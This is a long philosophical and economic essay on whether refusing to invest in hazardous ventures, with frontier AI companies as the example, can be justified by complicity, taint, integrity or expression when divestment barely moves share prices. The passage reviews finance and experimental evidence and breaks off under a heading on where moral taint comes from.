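# Moral taint, clean hands and expressive reasons for refusing to invest in hazardous ventures, with frontier AI as the test case

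## Why refusing to invest may change nothing, and why many investors refuse anyway

Moral refusal to invest means declining to own part of a company because of what the company does. The traditional targets are alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, whose shares investors call "sin stocks". Fossil fuel companies became targets later. Stanford University, for example, announced in May 2014 that it would sell its holdings in coal-mining firms (Davies and Van Wesep, 2015, *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*). Divestment means selling a holding on moral grounds, and exclusion is a rule against holding it at all. An investor who prefers engagement keeps the shares and uses votes, letters and meetings to change the company's conduct. Institutional investors, which invest pooled money for others, make many of the largest of these decisions. They include pension funds, endowments, charities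 and sovereign wealth funds.

A hazardous venture is a business whose normal activity imposes a risk of grave harm on people who have not agreed to bear it. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are a much-debated candidate. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet. Someone who thinks a company is risking other people's lives may well feel that they should not own any of it. But if they sell, somebody else will usually buy. The seller then seems to have no difference-making reason to sell, meaning no reason that depends on what the sale changes. Any remaining moral reason would have to be non-consequentialist, meaning that it rests at least partly on something other than results, such as duty, character or meaning.

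### A sale that leaves the company where it was

A hypothetical company has one billion shares, each trading at $50, and $4 billion in the bank. A pension fund owns three million of the shares, or 0.3% of the company. Its trustees conclude that the company's work endangers the public, so they sell the whole holding to an insurer, which pays the fund $150 million. The company still has $4 billion in the bank, the same staff and the same plans. The insurer will now receive the dividends on those shares and hold their three million votes.

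This sale took place in the secondary market, where investors trade existing shares among themselves and where almost all everyday share dealing happens. A company receives money for its shares only in the primary market, when it sells new ones. If the same company issues 20 million new shares at $50 to pay for a plant, it receives $1 billion, and a fund that buys 0.3% of the issue contributes $3 million towards construction. In a private funding round, which is how companies such as Anthropic raised their early capital, an investor's decision can affect the company's funding even more directly. A handful of investors negotiate with the company, and one of them may supply a large part of the money. If that investor withdraws, the others may ask for better terms or withdraw too.

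Refusing to invest may change nothing in the primary market, just as in the secondary one. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, sort investments by their net present value, which is what a project's future earnings are worth today minus what the project costs. An investor who funds a project with a negative net present value makes something happen, because no profit-seeker would have paid for it. But refusing to fund a project with a positive one probably prevents nothing, since plenty of others will step in. So an investor's choice in the primary market affects whose money the company spends, but whether a refusal changes what the company does depends on how many others are willing to invest instead.

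Moisson (2024), in *Social Responsibility, Consequentialism and Public Policy*, models this with a "green" and a "brown" technology, each with existing plants. If the price of brown shares is too low to make new brown plants worth building, someone who buys brown shares only takes over part of the existing plants, which would have run anyway, so neither buying nor refusing makes a difference. Above that price, each extra buyer leads to some extra brown construction, so refusing to buy reduces it. In the model, green investors earn less than brown ones exactly when their choices affect brown construction, so investors who give up no return by avoiding brown shares also have no effect on how much is built.

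### Whether divestment moves prices

A sale like the pension fund's could still affect the company in two ways. One is through shareholder votes, but this looks unpromising because an investor who sells from conscience has probably passed those votes to someone who cares less. Jonathan Berk, a finance professor at Stanford, told Gelfand (2021) in *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that selling on these grounds is, if anything, "going to make matters worse".

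Refusing to invest can also affect a company through its cost of capital, the return that investors demand for supplying it with money. Investors who sell their shares may have to accept a lower price to find buyers. A buyer who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return, so when the share price falls, the company must offer investors a higher return the next time it raises money. Some projects that were barely worth doing are then no longer worthwhile. If enough investors sell dirty shares and buy clean ones, dirty companies should grow more slowly. The mechanism is sound economics, and nearly all the disagreement is about the size of the effect.

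The campaign against apartheid is the most famous test. From the 1970s and 1980s onwards, universities, churches and pension funds came under pressure to drop companies that did business in South Africa. In 1999, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan examined how markets moved around particular events in the boycott. According to Davies and Van Wesep's summary, they found no discernible effect on the value of companies with South African ties or on South Africa's own financial markets. The study could have missed an effect if investors anticipated the events, and share prices would not measure the campaign's effect on public opinion or on governments' willingness to impose sanctions. The result still counts against the idea that the campaign worked by depriving companies of capital.

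Berk and van Binsbergen ask how large the price effect should be in theory. They compare a market in which all investors care only about risk and return with one in which some fraction refuses dirty shares. The others must then hold more dirty shares than they otherwise would, which leaves their portfolios less well diversified, and they want compensation for it. In Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), the slides for *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the resulting change in the gap between dirty and clean companies' cost of capital is approximately

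MRP × V × [γ / (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that shares pay over a safe asset, which they put at 6%. V is the share of the market's value that dirty companies make up, γ is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold them, and ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean returns. The last factor affects the result most. If dirty and clean shares rise and fall together, they are close substitutes and ρ² is near 1, so the remaining investors will take on more of the dirty ones for almost no extra return. The results are in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point.

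| Assumption | γ | V | ρ | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, using a stock index's own definition of "dirty" | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Refusers as numerous as the industry's highest estimates | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| "Dirty" means that no socially conscious fund holds the share | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

If the whole baseline effect fell on a dirty company with $10 billion of capital, it would cost that company about $440,000 a year. By the same formula, a large fund with a thousandth of all stock-market wealth would widen the gap by only about 0.02 basis points if it dropped every dirty share. The baseline figures imply that refusers would need about 82% of all wealth to widen it by a full percentage point, which fits Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that divestment would need the support of over 80% of the market.

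The effect is also small when investors refuse a single industry rather than a quarter of the stock market, even if the single industry has fewer substitutes. For an industry worth 5% of the market whose returns have a correlation of only 0.5 with the rest, with 2% of investors still refusing, the effect is again just under half a basis point, because the industry's smaller size offsets its weaker correlation. If the industry is also twice as volatile as the market, a possibility the short version of the formula leaves out, the effect quadruples but is still under two basis points.

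Berk and van Binsbergen also checked the prediction against share prices. The FTSE4Good US index admits companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, and the largest social index fund in the world follows a version of it. Using holdings from 2002 to 2021, they measured how a share's price changed when it entered or left. Prices rose 0.24% on entry, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because a share price reflects decades of profits, a rise of that size would lower the cost of capital by only around one basis point. The test is less convincing than the theory, though, because the fund held about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth about $50 trillion, and trades that small shouldn't be expected to move prices much. The result confirms that divestment on the present scale does little, but it doesn't show what a much larger movement would do.

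Some evidence suggests that shunning a company does raise its cost of capital. Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2009 that sin stocks have lower prices relative to the companies' book value, fewer institutional owners and higher returns than other shares, as one would expect if many investors shunned them and the rest demanded a higher return to hold them. More recent work by Chava (2014), Pástor and colleagues (2022) and Gormsen and colleagues (2023), among others, suggests that polluting firms face a higher cost of capital than clean ones. Economists still dispute how much of this comes from investors' moral choices, because polluters and tobacco companies also face lawsuits and new regulation, and even investors with no scruples would want a higher return for bearing those risks. Edmans also reported in 2011 that companies that treat their employees well earned unusually high returns, whereas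 their returns should have been lower if moral investors had bid up their price.

Davies and Van Wesep assume, as campaigners do, that refusing to invest has a large effect on share prices, and ask what follows. Their model has two companies with the same prospects, one of them harmful. With the paper's default numbers and uncorrelated profits, each share is worth 0.875. When half of all investors refuse the harmful company, its price falls to 0.75. The size of this discount depends on the two companies being poor substitutes. If their profits instead have Berk and van Binsbergen's correlation of 0.93, the prices become 0.74 and 0.76. Even the larger discount shrinks over time, because the people who bought at 0.75 earn more than everyone else, so their share of the economy's wealth grows while the refusers' share falls. Executives have little reason to respond in the meantime, because their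 shares and options usually reward returns after the grant date, and shunned shares have higher returns. The model omits stigma, as Davies and Van Wesep acknowledge, and social pressure on managers may be as effective as financial pressure.

A modest no-difference premise survives. If one investor refuses to hold a company's existing shares, the company's money and conduct will ordinarily be very nearly what they would have been anyway. A strict consequentialist will still care about the small difference that remains, because even a tiny change in the growth of a business that might do enormous harm is worth something. But this is a weak reason, and the votes and influence that a seller gives up can easily outweigh it. The premise is weaker for new share issues, and weaker still for private rounds in which replacement investors are scarce. It also leaves out the effect of a public refusal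 on other people, which does not depend on the share price.

### What investors will pay for

One explanation for why so many investors refuse, even though refusal changes so little, is that they overestimate their influence. Salespeople in this part of finance constantly talk about "impact". Berk told Gelfand that he saw nothing wrong with investors feeling good about choices they know have no effect, but he worried about managers charging for an effect that does not exist. Experiments can distinguish investors who overestimate their influence from those who know they have none, because an experimenter can control what an investment does and make sure the investor knows it.

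*The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest design. The researchers auctioned shares in invented companies to people recruited online, for real money. Each participant had $2 to spend, and a separate $1 was set aside for a charity of the participant's choice. An "ethical" company gave between 10 and 50 cents of its profit to the charity, an "unethical" one took a similar sum from the charity's $1 and paid it to shareholders, and a "neutral" one did neither. Participants named the most they would pay, and then a spinning wheel set the price. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the share at that price, so bidding honestly was the best strategy. To take part, people needed a perfect score on a quiz about who would receive what.

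In the baseline version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. In the "pivotal" version, the transfer happened only if she bought it. Let *s* be the dividend, *c* the amount that goes to charity, and *α* and *β* the value she places on each charity dollar when she does and does not own the share. Her best bid in the baseline version is *s* + (*α* − *β*)*c*. If she cares only about the good done, *α* equals *β*, and she should bid *s* and ignore the charity, since her bid cannot affect it. In the pivotal version, her best bid is *s* + *αc*. So if people care at all about what happens to the charity when they don't own the share, bids should respond more strongly to *c* in the pivotal version.

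Participants in the baseline version bid as though each dollar a company gave to charity, or took from it, was worth 61 cents to them. Making the transfer depend on the purchase did not materially change this, so the estimated *β* was roughly zero. The unethical company is the closest laboratory parallel to the pension fund's 0.3%. Participants bid less for its shares, giving up money for themselves, even though they knew this would not save the charity a cent. They were also much less willing to give to the charity directly than to overpay for a share in a generous company, although the overpayment went to the experimenter and only a direct gift would have helped the charity.

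The stakes were much smaller than a pension fund's, with only one dollar in the charity pot. Bonnefon and colleagues found the same behaviour when they multiplied the stakes by five. They also repeated the experiment with college-educated people who said they used a share-trading platform, and saw only a slight sign of concern for impact. Professional trustees might behave differently, but these participants did not overestimate their influence, which is enough to show that the deflating answer is incomplete.

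Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, instead tested whether investors who can have an effect care how big it is. They recruited members of a Dutch association for private investors, who were about 61 on average and much wealthier than most people. Each chose between two funds with the same risk and past return, one of which also cut carbon dioxide emissions. A €1,000 investment in that fund would cut emissions by half a ton for half of the 196 people in the final sample, and by five tons for the rest. The researchers raised the fee on the preferred fund until the investor switched. Ten randomly picked participants had €1,000 invested according to their choices, and the researchers paid for real emission cuts.

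Investors would give up €42.49 on average to save half a ton and €48.78 to save five tons, ten times as much. The difference between the two amounts could easily be due to chance. Inattention does not explain this result, because 95% could state the exact tonnage afterwards, and those offered five tons agreed more strongly that the fund made a meaningful contribution to limiting climate change. The method could also detect a tenfold difference. When Heeb and colleagues varied past returns instead, investors offered €12.82 for an extra half a percentage point a year and €121.22 for an extra five. A separate group of 125 wealthy people who described themselves as impact investors was just as insensitive to the number of tons. Willingness to pay was correlated with how good people felt about choosing the sustainable fund, and the tonnage did not affect that feeling.

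The two experiments disagree on how much the size of the benefit matters to investors. Bonnefon and colleagues' bidders paid about twice as much for twice the charity, whereas the Dutch investors barely distinguished half a ton of carbon dioxide from five tons. Heeb and colleagues suggest that the units explain the difference, because anyone can weigh a dollar for charity against a dollar of dividend, but few people have a price in mind for a ton of carbon dioxide. That seems right, and it suggests that many investors do care how good or bad a company is, if they can measure it, but care much less about whether their own money makes it better or worse.

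A third set of experiments examined who objects to sin stocks. In *Deontological and Utilitarian Responses to Sacrificial Dilemmas Predict Disapproval of Sin Stocks*, Niszczota, Białek and Conway gave American participants ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version a terrible act, such as killing a baby, prevents something worse, such as the death of a village, while in the other the same act prevents something milder, such as hard labour. People who reject the act in both versions score high on a "deontological" scale, which measures refusal to do harm whatever the outcome. People who accept it only when it does more good than harm score high on a "utilitarian" scale, which measures sensitivity to outcomes. The method scores the two tendencies separately, so a person can score high or low on both.

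In the first study, 337 people rated how morally appropriate it would be to invest in seven sin industries, such as fur and gambling, and seven ordinary ones, such as water utilities. On a scale from 1 to 7, ordinary shares averaged 6.14 and sin stocks 3.29. People who scored higher on deontological (rule-minded) thinking rated sin stocks more harshly, and so did people who scored higher on utilitarian (outcome-minded) thinking. Neither group rated ordinary shares more harshly. Niszczota and colleagues had predicted the effect only for the rule-minded. A typical step up the deontological scale widened the gap between ordinary shares and sin stocks by about half a point, and a similar step up the utilitarian scale widened it by about a quarter of a point. People low on both scales were the most lenient. The pattern held in a second study of 402 people, which asked about companies that had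 abandoned a socially responsible policy, and in a third study of 558 people, where both effects were larger.

This complicates the simple view that consequentialists engage and deontologists divest. But it doesn't show that outcome-minded people reject the premise that refusing to invest makes no difference. Participants judged only whether investing in each share was morally appropriate. Some may have assumed that buying helps the company, and others may have been rating the industry rather than the purchase.

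### From motives to reasons

Together the experiments make it hard to argue that people refuse on moral grounds only because they misunderstand markets. Some people accept a worse deal to avoid owning a harmful company even when they know that refusing has no other effect. Bonnefon and colleagues call such preferences "deontological", but the bids alone don't justify that label. Someone who pays to keep a share out of her portfolio may be following a duty, but she might make the same bid to protect her self-image, out of something like disgust, or for the pleasant feeling that Heeb and colleagues measured.

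Bids also cannot show that the refusers are right. A critic could argue that if people will pay almost the same for half a ton as for five, their moral feelings about investments are a poor guide to what matters, and a trustee should not spend other people's money on them. This criticism weakens any case for refusal that rests on its popularity, but not an argument that doesn't depend on how people feel. Plenty of people keep promises because breaking them feels bad, and there are still good reasons to keep promises. In Moisson's model, the right choice depends heavily on the investor's moral standard, which bids cannot settle. An investor who answers only for the effects of her own purchase should sometimes buy brown shares and clean up the plants. One who answers for the average effect of everyone invested in the technology, or for what would follow if everyone copied her, should always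 prefer green shares.

Four kinds of reason could justify the pension fund's sale even if the company carries on as before. The first is connection. Owning part of a company may make its conduct partly the owner's, so that the fund shares responsibility for the danger. The second is taint, which means that the association itself may stain the fund's moral standing, even if the fund shares no responsibility. The third is integrity, since the fund would betray its own commitments by profiting from what it exists to oppose. The fourth is expressive, since the fund expresses a view of the company's conduct by holding or selling the shares, whether or not anyone is listening.

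## How owning shares could make a company's conduct partly the owner's

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, and it requires some connection between the two parties. The pension fund in the earlier example is not answerable for companies it has never dealt with. If owning 0.3% of a company makes the fund answerable for the danger that company creates, something about ownership must explain why. The main candidates are the money an investor supplies, the profit an investor receives and the authority on which the directors act. The arguments from taint, integrity and expression also depend on the answer, because if the shares create no real connection to the company, holding them can hardly taint the fund or betray its principles.

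### Supplying the money

Irvine (1987), in *The Ethics of Investing*, argued that what makes an investment objectionable is that it enables others to do wrong. He rejected the popular views that investing in an evil company is always wrong and that the wrong lies in setting out to benefit from other people's misdeeds. Because one small investor rarely enables anything, he said a buyer should ask whether this sort of investment would enable wrongdoing if many people made it. On his account, someone who answers yes and buys anyway has acted wrongly.

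The test does apply to the pension fund, at least in part, because enough buyers of existing shares can lower a company's cost of capital. But it is hard to see why one investor should be bound by what would happen if many others did the same. Budolfson gives a counterexample to this kind of reasoning in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*. A crowd is stampeding, and people will die unless everyone stops. Not everyone will stop, and anyone who stops alone will probably be trampled without helping anybody. It would be wonderful if everyone stopped, but it doesn't follow that any one person must. A defender of the test could answer that an investor, unlike someone in a stampede, loses little by holding back, but the investor would still need a reason to refuse.

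The enabling account also assigns responsibility oddly. If enabling were all that mattered, someone who bought newly issued shares in 1990 and sold them a year later would be more responsible for what the company does this year than its present owners, who bought their shares from other investors.

Larmer (1997), in a reply also called *The Ethics of Investing*, argued that Irvine had dismissed the ban on investing in evil companies too soon, and that the enabling test presupposes it. Larmer is partly right. Almost any share purchase, if enough people make it, helps a company do whatever it does, so nobody can apply the test without first deciding that the company's business is wrong. But judging the business wrong doesn't commit anyone to the further rule that nobody may ever invest in the company, which is what Irvine rejected.

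Enabling works much better as an account of private funding. In 2024 American prosecutors accused the founder of Done Global, a telemedicine start-up, of illegally distributing forty million pills of Adderall and other stimulants. Three venture capital firms had backed the company. Jennings (2025), in *Criminal Investors*, suggests that without them Done might have grown more slowly and sold fewer pills, kept pace with the regulations, or never started. Investors' money can pay the start-up costs of a crime or fund its growth, and the pressure to grow that comes with it can push staff into crimes they would not otherwise have committed. The money has the same effect whether or not the investor knows about the crime, but criminal law distinguishes between investors by their intent. Even so, Jennings would prosecute only individuals who knowingly make a substantial contribution to serious crime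 at a private company, whose position is very different from that of a pension fund holding 0.3% of a listed company.

### Sharing the proceeds

Norway had to settle the question for holdings about the size of the pension fund's. Its Petroleum Fund, which invests the country's oil revenues abroad, owned on average 0.2 to 0.4% of the shares in its markets in 2003, and its rules capped it at 3% of any one company. The Graver Committee (2003), in the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, proposed ethical guidelines for it. The committee accepted that trading in shares and bonds has no direct effect on a company's funds, so a financial investor is unlikely to be an accomplice if only consequences count. It also said the fund should sell only to avoid complicity in future wrongs, not to punish a company for past ones.

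The committee's next example was a bank robbery. A person who holds the door open for the robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have got out alone. So a person can be complicit by giving help that wasn't needed. The robber's children are not accomplices, although the robberies pay for their upbringing. Nor is a seller of burglar alarms, who makes more money when there are more burglaries. So profiting from a wrong is not enough to make someone complicit.

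These examples rule out two simple theories, but a shareholder doesn't clearly resemble anyone in them. Someone who buys shares from another investor is not obviously like someone who holds a door, because the purchase doesn't help the company. The committee nonetheless concluded that owning shares in a company that can be expected to commit grossly unethical acts may amount to complicity. It relied on three features of ownership: the investment is aimed directly at returns from the company, it creates a lasting connection, and the investor is free not to make it. These features explain the easy cases, since the robber's children had no choice and the alarm seller has no connection with the burglars.

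It doesn't separate owners from suppliers, though. A caterer who signs a ten-year contract to run the canteen at a cigarette factory also freely chooses a lasting connection with the company in order to earn money from it. If anything, the caterer helps the company more than a shareholder who bought from another investor. Yet most people would hold the shareholder more responsible for the cigarettes, if they held either responsible. The committee's limiting conditions are more persuasive. The committee asked how systematic the wrongdoing is, what the investor knows or could find out, and whether the investor has any chance to discourage it. It also excused investors for acts that nobody could have foreseen or that the company could not control. Any sensible account would include conditions like these, but they help judge how strong a tie is without explaining why it exists.

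### Acting on the owner's behalf

The directors run the company for the shareholder, but not for the caterer. Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, bases an argument on this difference. He begins with what it means to act on someone's behalf. If you appoint an agent to buy you a luxury car and she picks a Jaguar, she bought it on your behalf, even though you never authorised a Jaguar. An agent's authority usually has unspoken limits, so one who speeds to deliver your message and causes a crash was not speeding on your behalf. But those limits can cease to apply. If a crime boss sends someone to collect a debt that can only be collected by violence, the boss has authorised violence, because the gang's habits have removed the usual limit.

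The argument has three premises:

1. A company's directors set its broad course on behalf of each shareholder.
2. It is generally wrong to let others commit a sustained series of wrongs on your behalf, if you can prevent that without violating anyone's rights.
3. A small shareholder cannot stop a company's wrongs, but she can stop it from committing them on her behalf, and the only way to do so is not to own the shares.

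It follows that nobody should buy shares in a company set on sustained wrongdoing unless they are able and willing to stop it.

Langtry defends the claim about directors by tracing authority upwards. A manager who signs a contract has authority from the chief executive, who has it from the board, which has it from the shareholders. The shareholders collectively are not a separate body that could authorise the board. Holders of 51% of the shares do not become the sole source of the board's authority by winning a vote, just as a court's ruling carries the authority of the whole court and not only of the majority. Langtry concludes that each shareholder authorises the board, on condition that the others do too.

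The claim covers only the broad pattern of activity that serves the company's mission and fits its actual policy. A clerk who embezzles, for example, is not acting for the shareholders. A hazardous venture's danger comes from its normal business, so the claim covers the activity that creates it. But Langtry sets aside companies that do serious harm without clearly acting wrongly. His argument therefore applies to a hazardous venture only if imposing the risk is wrong, which the venture's defenders will deny.

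The most secure premise is that you share responsibility when you let others do wrong for you. If your press secretary lies in a statement issued on your behalf, you are partly responsible, and more so if you knew and did nothing. It is hardly an excuse that she would have told the same lies for her next employer. Ignorance isn't much of a defence either. Daskal (2013), in *Saving for Retirement without Harming Others*, argues that anyone who authorises another person to act for them must make some effort to check that the agent behaves, so a shareholder who never checks can be complicit in wrongs she would have discovered. Daskal holds shareholders only partly responsible, and doesn't think they should normally be punished for a company's crimes.

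Langtry doubts that a shareholder can keep her shares and disown the company's wrongs by writing to the board that her authorisation depends on its permitting no pattern of wrongdoing. If the board breaks the condition, her authorisation lapses and she becomes a shareholder who has not authorised the board, which the premise about directors rules out. This argument is convincing only to someone who already accepts that premise. For people who don't, he offers the fallback that it is wrong to buy the shares unless you can stop the misconduct or you take active and adequate steps to distance yourself from it.

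Existing owners face a further problem, because they can usually give up their shares only by selling them to someone else. The philosopher Steven Cahn pointed out that if owning certain shares is immoral, and entangling others in immorality is immoral too, then selling the shares is also immoral. Gordon and Sadowsky, in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, judged that two published attempts to solve this had failed. A seller might say that the buyer would otherwise have bought the same shares from somebody else. But someone who refuses to own the shares cannot comfortably use that excuse, having already rejected similar reasoning as grounds for keeping them. A better answer is that the buyer has the same information and makes her own choice. The seller doesn't entangle her by accepting her offer, because she already wants to own the company.

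### Whether buying a share authorises anybody

The argument's weakest step is the claim that a buyer authorises the board. Langtry anticipates the objection that this is "sheer fiction", since most buyers are thinking about their savings, not appointing agents. He replies that fictions can express moral truths, as when people talk about what an airline intends, although an airline has no mind. He adds that law and morality often treat one act as amounting to another. Someone who signs a contract without reading it has consented to its terms, and he thinks a shareholder should likewise be treated as having authorised the board.

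The comparison with contracts is the better reply, but it doesn't settle the matter. One good reason to hold people to contracts they haven't read is that the other side relies on the signature. A board doesn't rely on the pension fund's purchase, because it had full authority before the purchase and would have kept it if the deal had fallen through. Shareholders are also unusual principals. Someone who hires a lawyer can instruct or dismiss her, but the pension fund alone can't do either to the board. *Socially Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior* (2026) points out that managers make a firm's business decisions in the first instance. Investors who would sacrifice profit for some other goal must work indirectly, for instance by electing directors who share it. The Norwegian government's committee noted that even an owner of 3% cannot give the directors instructions.

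The comparison with a court also raises a problem. A ruling carries the whole court's authority, but nobody blames a dissenting judge for the majority's decision. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who votes against the directors and explains why is not responsible in the way a silent one is, even if the board governs in both their names.

Participation might be a firmer basis than authorisation for holding shareholders responsible. In *Complicity*, the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally do their part in a collective project are accountable for what the group does, even if no single part makes a difference. On this view, shareholders are not to blame for buying shares, but they must help repair the damage from a company's accidents when the company cannot pay. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, thinks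 that even this misapplies the theory, because shareholders take part in the stock market and not in the companies. An investor in an index fund, which buys every share on a list, cannot leave one company out, and members of a pension scheme may be unable to find out what it owns. On Smith's view, they answer only for gains that came from wrongdoing. This is persuasive for savers who never chose the company, but much less so for trustees who have studied it, concluded that it endangers the public and kept the shares.

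Trustees who hold a company's shares do less than authorise its conduct, but more than profit from it. An investor can buy a contract from a bank that pays whatever the shares pay, and so make the same money as a shareholder without a vote or any standing in the company. A shareholder also accepts that the directors will run the business partly for her, for as long as she keeps her shares. She isn't the source of their authority, but once she knows what they are doing, it is fair to ask why she hasn't sold.

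Langtry thinks an investor may buy into a badly behaved company if her holding is large enough to end the misconduct and she means to end it within a reasonable time. A small holder should also ask whether enough others would join in to give them reasonable prospects together. The exception is sensible, even though the company still commits its wrongs on the reformer's behalf until the reform succeeds, so good results can evidently outweigh that. If they can, it looks arbitrary to allow the investment only when investors are able to stop the wrongs. A group of shareholders with a one-in-three chance of ending a grave danger may have a better case for staying than a controlling owner who is sure to end a minor one. The ban is therefore better understood as a presumption, which weakens as the prospects of reform improve.

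### When almost every portfolio is implicated

Langtry also applies the argument to someone who buys shares in an investment company that holds small stakes in wrongdoers. He thinks she should not buy, because the company's board invests on her behalf, whether it picks the wrongdoers deliberately or follows a financial formula that will predictably include some. He excuses some people whose jobs force them into a pension scheme, but thinks they may owe something in return, such as lobbying the scheme to screen its investments.

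Kolers (2001), in *Ethical Investing*, reaches the "austere conclusion" that people ought to withdraw from the standard forms of investment altogether, because investment is so pervasive in a modern economy that anyone who uses these forms has little hope of avoiding a share in immoral activities. As an alternative to withdrawal, he argues that shareholder activism with moral goals is, under certain circumstances, a valuable way to take part in a deeply flawed system, and he compares it to taking part in democratic politics.

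If activism excuses shareholders because it works, few small shareholders can use the excuse. Sandberg (2011) finds theoretical reasons to expect that filing or voting on shareholder resolutions will rarely change a company's conduct. He is more hopeful about radically self-sacrificing campaigns that catch the attention of powerful people outside the corporate world, but a pension fund is unlikely to run one. Perhaps activism excuses shareholders because open dissent changes what it means to stay, as it seems to for the dissenting judge. The analogy with politics is then awkward, because a shareholder can sell in seconds but a citizen who objects to her government cannot easily emigrate. Kolers could reply that the shareholder would only be moving her money to another implicated company. But even if every portfolio includes implicated companies, some holdings are surely worse than others,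 and an investor needs a way to tell which.

### Whether duty can explain acts that change nothing

Budolfson, who writes mainly about consumers, draws the harsher conclusion that existing duty-based theories have as much trouble as consequentialism with acts that make no difference. On this view, someone who believes in duties can't simply say that taking part is wrong.

A duty not to cause harm does not explain why buying meat from cruelly treated animals would be wrong. People in Australia and New Zealand buy meat much as Americans do, but farmers there generally treat animals better, so the main cause of the cruelty in America must be the choices of producers and governments rather than shoppers. A duty not to benefit wrongdoers does not explain it either, because if one purchase has no effect on a producer's output, it probably has no effect on the producer's profits. A general duty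 to avoid complicity forbids far too much. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights and almost all goods are transported using oil, so such a duty would make almost all shopping wrong.

Shareholders are more closely tied to an oil company's conduct than drivers who buy its fuel, because the company is run for its shareholders. This partly answers the objection that taint would spread to almost everyone who deals with a company, however indirectly. But a diversified fund owns shares in the oil company, the haulier and the supermarket, so the same problem arises for anyone who invests in the fund.

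Budolfson's own solution is the best available. He proposes that a person's reason to avoid an act grows with how *essential* the harm behind it is. The harm is more essential the more the world would have to change for the same act to succeed with no harm behind it. If criminals control the supply of avocados, buying one need not be seriously wrong, because the avocados could easily have reached the shop without them. The reason to avoid buying one would be stronger if avocados grew only when watered with human blood. In another example, a skin cream contains a substance that its makers can get only by killing people, one for every 100,000 bottles. A rival cream involves no killing, but its factories use more fuel and materials, and their suppliers' misconduct does the same total harm. Even if a single purchase of either cream changes nothing, most people think a patient who needs one must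 choose the second.

Applied to shares, this gives an investor the ranking that the austere conclusion lacks. A food company could drop a corrupt supplier and remain much the same business, whereas a cigarette company has to sell something deadly. For a hazardous venture, the question is whether the risk is essential to the business, since the harm may never happen. If ordinary precautions would remove most of the danger, it is inessential, and the owners have more reason to press for the precautions than to sell their shares. If the product cannot be made without exposing the public to the danger, an owner who wants the business to succeed wants something that carries the danger with it.

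Budolfson's theory has two weaknesses. First, he leaves open how to measure the distance between the actual world and a harmless one, and says the weightings should reflect our considered judgments about cases. That makes it easy to fit the theory to the verdicts one already holds. Second, his most vivid examples involve human bodies, including a comparison between watches made under the Nazis and soap made from their victims. Revulsion or respect for the dead might explain people's reactions just as well. The cigarette company example produces a weaker version of the same reaction without the gore, which is some evidence that essentiality matters in its own right.

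### What is left for a direct shareholder

An investor who leads a private funding round may be complicit in the oldest sense, because the company might not have been able to do the harm without the money. The company might also have needed the money from buyers in a public share issue, but only from the buyers as a group. The pension fund, which holds existing shares, gave the company no money, and the example of the robber's children shows that receiving dividends alone doesn't make it an accomplice. It is connected to the danger because it knowingly remains one of the owners for whom the directors run the business.

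This is a real reason to sell, and it is strongest if the trustees understand the danger, the company could not do business without it, and they have no realistic prospect of reducing it by working with other shareholders. It is weaker if the danger came as a surprise or the fund is part of a serious effort to end it. Holding only a small stake probably reduces the fund's share of responsibility, and on Kutz's view it would also reduce what the fund owes toward repairing any harm, but the fund is still partly responsible. Langtry accepts that a high enough cost can excuse an investor from the duty. For a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies and is thinking of dropping one, the cost will usually be low.

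## Moral taint: what it is and whether money can carry it

A supporter dies and leaves a children's charity her investments. At their first annual review, the trustees discover that the portfolio includes £40,000 of shares in a company that stores explosives beside a town, where an accident could kill hundreds. The shares have already paid the charity £1,000 in dividends. Nobody at the charity chose the shares or knew about them, so it would be unfair to call the charity an accomplice, though the word might fit a fund that studied the company and kept its stake. Many trustees would still feel that the money was dirty and that they had something to put right.

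Moral taint is the stain that mere association with wrongdoing may leave, and it would explain that feeling. Many investors say they want to avoid something like it. In a survey of ethical investors cited in *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets* (Mildenberger, 2019), 84% wished to avoid harmful companies and 69% wanted their investments to be ethically clean.

### A stain without a fault

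People usually call someone guilty when she did something wrong, or failed to do something she ought to have done, and others can fairly blame her for it. Moral taint doesn't require fault. On Philosophy Talk's *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?* (2014), the philosopher Larry May traced the idea to the ancient Greeks, who thought of taint as a kind of pollution. His example was Oedipus, who killed his father and slept with his mother without knowing who they were. May considers him tainted but not blameworthy.

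*Feeling Responsible* (2024), an article about the emotions people have when someone close to them does harm, has a purer example than Oedipus, who did kill someone. Martha, a high-school student, learns that her late grandfather was an engineer on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bombs that America dropped on Japan. She knows she can't be to blame for something that happened long before she was born, but she feels connected to the bombings in a way that a stranger would not.

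Blame and punishment make no sense as responses to taint, so philosophers who believe in it recommend shame, distancing and atonement. Shame fits because it concerns what a person is, whereas guilt concerns what she did, a distinction that goes back to the psychologist Helen Block Lewis. Distancing means cutting or disowning the connection, and atonement means trying to make up for the wrong. The American senator Thad Cochran refused to sign the Senate's apology for failing to pass laws against lynching, explaining that he regretted the lynchings but was not culpable. That answer is complete if only guilt can call for a response, but someone who believes in taint can reply that he still had something to answer for as a member of the Senate.

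### Where the stain comes from

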